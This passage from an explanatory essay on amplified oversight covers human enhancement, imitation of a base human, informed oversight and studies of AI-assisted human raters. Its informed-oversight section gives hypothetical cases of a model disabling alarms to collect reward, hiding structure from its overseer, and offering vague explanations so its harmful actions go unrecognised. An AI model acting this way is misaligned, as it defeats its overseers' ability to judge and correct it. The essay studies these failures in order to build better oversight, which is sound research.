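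They didn't settle the matter. A model of Hugh's one-day copies can mostly avoid it, since a person can learn only a limited amount in a day. But the problems that seem to need more time, such as learning calculus from arithmetic, are the ones that require the person to learn a lot along the way.

### Enhancing people biologically

The essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons why human intelligence amplification (HIA) might make an AI catastrophe more likely. HIA means making people more intelligent, by an imagined 30 to 50 IQ points in its strong form. It shares the word "amplification" with iterated amplification only by coincidence. The essay's author favours enhancement on balance and doesn't believe all the reasons listed.

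Possible ways to make people smarter include brain implants, embryo selection and editing embryos' genes. Companies already screen embryos for parents who want to lower their children's risk of disease. One commenter estimated that with $200 million to $1 billion, strong genetic enhancement might become technically possible within five to ten years. The children would then have to grow up. Another commenter guessed that the whole process would take 50 years.

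The main argument for enhancement is that enhanced people would foresee more problems. Every copy missed the resale value because Hugh didn't think of it, and a more capable Hugh would think of more such things. More capable designers of the tree would too. The essay argues that most of the important problems in AI alignment will appear only in systems with fully general intelligence, so experiments on earlier systems reveal little and researchers have to anticipate the failures. One commenter thought that even 20 or 30 extra points might make a significant difference, because humans are probably only just past the minimum intelligence needed to have technology at all.

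The essay's most relevant objection for HCH is that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. The essay compares such people to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. People can measure IQ fairly easily, so they would learn to raise it, while humility and caution might not improve. An enhanced Hugh of this kind would find faster ways to make the toast but would be no more likely to notice which of them stop the user from interfering.

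Another commenter pointed out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This suggests that intelligence does little to improve people's judgement about what matters. It is weaker evidence about how they would perform in a tree, where someone would ask and pay them to look for failures.

Enhancement could also change what people want. The essay suggests that some methods might alter interests or values directly, that people who choose enhancement might be unusually willing to ignore warnings, and that the cleverest people in the world might become overconfident. Society would also be worse at noticing when enhanced people were mistaken or lying. Developers who knew Hugh well would know less about the enhanced Hugh, and their testers would struggle to judge his answers. Another concern in the essay is that a close-knit group of enhanced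 people would share each other's errors and do little to correct them, a problem that copies of one person already have.

Finally, enhancement could speed up dangerous work. Some AI research depends mainly on difficult ideas, so more capable people would advance it more than they would advance regulation, which takes a lot of explaining and negotiating. The essay predicts that alignment research would gain less than capabilities research, partly because it is harder to divide among many people. These effects depend on enhancement being open to everyone. They would be much smaller if a project enhanced only the few people it needed for its tree, but the essay considers restricted access largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

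### What it takes to copy a capable person

A model still has to imitate whoever is at the base. Yudkowsky saw the appeal of an exact copy, since a copy of a good person would have the same good intentions, but he argued that copying someone exactly is generally harder than outdoing them. It is easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than one whose moves a scholar can't tell from Shusaku's. Similarly, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

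On this argument, an AI that nobody could distinguish from a person would need all of that person's abilities on top of its own, and would probably be smarter than any human. Developers would need this AI before the first round of amplification, so its safety couldn't come from amplification. Yudkowsky thought this applied even to imitating people with an IQ of 90 for a day. Putting a mechanic, a genius or an enhanced person at the base raises the requirement further.

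Developers could settle for an inexact copy, but what the copy gets wrong matters. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with an agent exactly like Christiano but five IQ points duller. He would not trust one that merely passes for human in conversation, since it could do anything a human wouldn't detect. His example was a program that solves Rubik's cubes and also secretly uses the computer's memory to send phone signals. Checking that the program solves the cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else.

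One way to catch unfaithful copies is to train a million different predictors of the person, find questions on which they disagree, and ask the real person. Suppose that a predictor is faithful except that it takes a millionth of the probability away from what the person would really say and gives it to messages of its own. Each test then reduces its odds against a faithful predictor by only one part in a million. After a million tests, the odds have fallen to

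0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of their starting value. Reducing them to a thousandth takes about seven million tests, and each test is a person thinking for a day. That is about 28,000 years of work, from the kind of person whom developers would find hardest to recruit. Christiano guessed that a better method would need only a fixed number of tests for each bad predictor, but he had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors anyway.

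His main reply was that he doesn't rely on perfect imitation, which he agreed would avoid the problem but didn't think was plausible. He expects imperfect copies that will "mess up all over the place", and wants to arrange training so that a copy can be much less intelligent than the original without starting to optimise for something harmful. This relies on an overseer who can recognise an action's harmful side effects, and on methods for finding the rare situations in which a model would behave badly. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

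If Christiano is right, a smarter base doesn't require an even smarter model. But if the model can imitate the mechanic only as well as it could imitate Hugh, little of the mechanic's extra skill reaches the tree. The model also has to become more capable in every round, whoever is at the base, because it has to imitate the person together with all the helpers trained so far.

### Knowing what the model knows

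The overseer's role in Christiano's reply is called informed oversight. An informed overseer can work out everything the trained model knows about how good a proposed action is, and being smarter than the model in general isn't enough for that.

Suppose an AI guards a computer network, and its overseer rewards it whenever there is no sign of an attack. The AI can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the alarms. If it has learned that a certain software change silences the alarms, but the change looks harmless to the overseer, the overseer will reward it for disabling them. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more abstract example. An agent is supposed to produce a string of random digits. It may have chosen all the digits at random, or it may have put 111 in front of some random digits and scrambled the result with a function. The overseer can't tell which from the string,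 though the agent knows.

Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't simply approve whatever had worked before. Christiano replied that this leads back to the original problem, because the action may only have seemed to work, for reasons that are represented in the model but unknown to the overseer. But an overseer who rejects everything they don't understand ends up with a less capable AI than developers who accept such actions. Dai noticed that people also rely on "it worked last time" in their own decisions, but in that case nobody is searching through possible actions for one that will fool them.

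A smarter base human helps less than one might expect. Training teaches a model patterns from an enormous amount of data, and even a brilliant person with the same data might not find them. Christiano proposes that the overseer be a person working with many copies of the previous model, and that this overseer be able to see inside the new model. For instance, the new model could share its internal parts with a second model that explains its actions. In Hubinger's version, the amplified system also inspects the model during training each time the target it is learning to imitate changes. An overseer can use ten times as much compute as the model, as long as it judges fewer than one in ten of the model's actions.

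Defenders of this kind of scheme point out that the overseer only needs to be slightly smarter than the system it helps to train. For example, a trustworthy system with an IQ of 199 could help to train one with an IQ of 200. Sceptics agree that this would be very useful but doubt that anyone will have a trustworthy system to start with.

Developers could also reward the model for good explanations by adding a bonus to the overseer's rating of its action, based on how informative its explanation is. Saunders pointed out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this can fail when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful action gets a rating of 0.9 if the overseer doesn't understand it and 0.2 if they do, and that a full explanation gets a bonus of 0.5 and a vague one 0.1. The model then gets 0.7 in total for a full explanation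 and 1.0 for a vague one. A larger bonus would fix this case, but to set it, the developers would have to know how much a model could gain by hiding something.

Researchers are now trying to train models for this work. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains an observer to answer questions about how a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, behaves as an assistant. It compares this method with asking the assistant itself, showing the conversation to a more capable model, and using models that read the assistant's internal activity. It also gives larger models the observer's training, which separates the benefit of being smarter, which a smarter person at the base has, from the benefit of being the model in question, which that person lacks.

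### Assistants from inside the scheme, and tools from outside

Hugh has AI assistance from the first rounds of amplification onwards, so in one sense every base overseer is AI-assisted. Developers have an argument for trusting these assistants, because the first learned to imitate Hugh working alone and each later one learned to imitate Hugh working with an earlier assistant. The argument may fail at some step, but developers know what they would have to check.

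A commercial chatbot has no such chain. If Hugh consults one at every node, its advice enters the whole tree without any argument that the chatbot is trying to help. The copies of Hugh share its mistakes, and an attacker who can influence the chatbot can reach every copy. Any test of Hugh's responses would have to include the chatbot, and the developers would have to repeat the test for each new version. A calculator doesn't cause these problems because anyone can check its answers and it gives no persuasive arguments.

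The distinction has become less clear in practice. The models in the 2018 experiments were trained from scratch, but developers now would probably start with a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Even the first assistant would then have habits it never learned from Hugh, and the developers would need some form of informed oversight to identify them.

One advantage of an outside tool is that it can make imitation easier. If the trained model is allowed to use the same tool, it only needs to learn what Hugh does with the tool's answers.

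### What AI help has done for human judges

Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind's term for using AI to help people judge AI. The goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. In DeepMind's example, an AI has written a contract of several thousand pages. A second AI points to a few lines that contain a flaw, so a lawyer has to judge only those lines. The lawyer still has to recognise the flaw when shown it, and some researchers expect this kind of help to work only for judges above a minimum level of ability.

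*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. In the study, 475 online workers and an AI with a search engine judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. The AI then decided the sentences on which its confidence was above 62%, and people decided the other 280.

| Who decides | Correct on all sentences |
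|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without help | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The combination worked because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences that were hard for it (71.3% versus 60.5%). Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on those sentences, each with a separate group of about 72 people. Only one improved accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. It showed them search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

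Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85% correct when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled out the benefit. Showing raters two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right.

In a later round, the same pool of workers had become more practised, and an average rater was right 82.7% of the time without help. The evidence no longer gave a significant improvement, and the complete output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters worse. Some of the change may have come from which workers stayed. Still, for HCH, it suggests that a tool that helps an average Hugh could hold back a better one. Developers who improved both the person and the tools would have to test them together.

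Later studies on other tasks found less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and online workers on 1,886 questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, and majority votes of the workers got 49.9%. Sending people the questions on which the AI was unsure raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, too little for a study of this size to detect reliably. On a set of those hard questions, seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but most of the gain came from questions the AI had got right, and the improvement on those it had got wrong was not statistically significant.

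The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from existing test sets and covered tasks that resemble oversight work, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Some people saw an AI's three most likely answers, with reasons and in random order. For others, an AI split the question into subtasks, and they filled in or corrected the answers. Three people judged each question, and their most common answer counted.

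| Help | All questions, without help | All questions, with help | Questions the AI got wrong, without help | Questions the AI got wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three likeliest answers (from Sonnet) | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks (from Gemini) | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The overall figures hardly moved, but people with AI help were much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Without help, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. With Sonnet's three answers, that share was about 7%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the three answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't establish cause. But if the pattern holds, more of the errors in a tree that uses the same tool at every node will be shared across nodes, and voting doesn't remove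 shared errors.

People are still a better second opinion than another AI because their errors are less correlated with an AI's (0.41 with either Sonnet or Gemini, against 0.60 between the two). Always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and the unassisted people's would have given 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But none of the automatic rules that Shi and colleagues tried could reliably make that choice. On average, across 260 combinations of data and method, even the best rule did slightly worse than trusting whichever source was better overall. Longer working times didn't consistently make people more accurate, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve Hugh just by giving him more time.

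Both studies used online workers and few if any experts, and Xu and colleagues note that experts might do much better on specialist questions. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, and showing them evidence instead of verdicts.

The experiments with subtasks come closest to a node in Hugh's tree, except that the AI did the splitting. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine parts and gave people the fifth or so that it was least sure of. This helped on questions that fell into independent parts, such as looking up facts, but didn't help at all with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding something, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In Shi and colleagues'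 test of cultural knowledge, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. In either set-up, a more capable person would have had little chance to do better unless they asked what the subtasks had left out.
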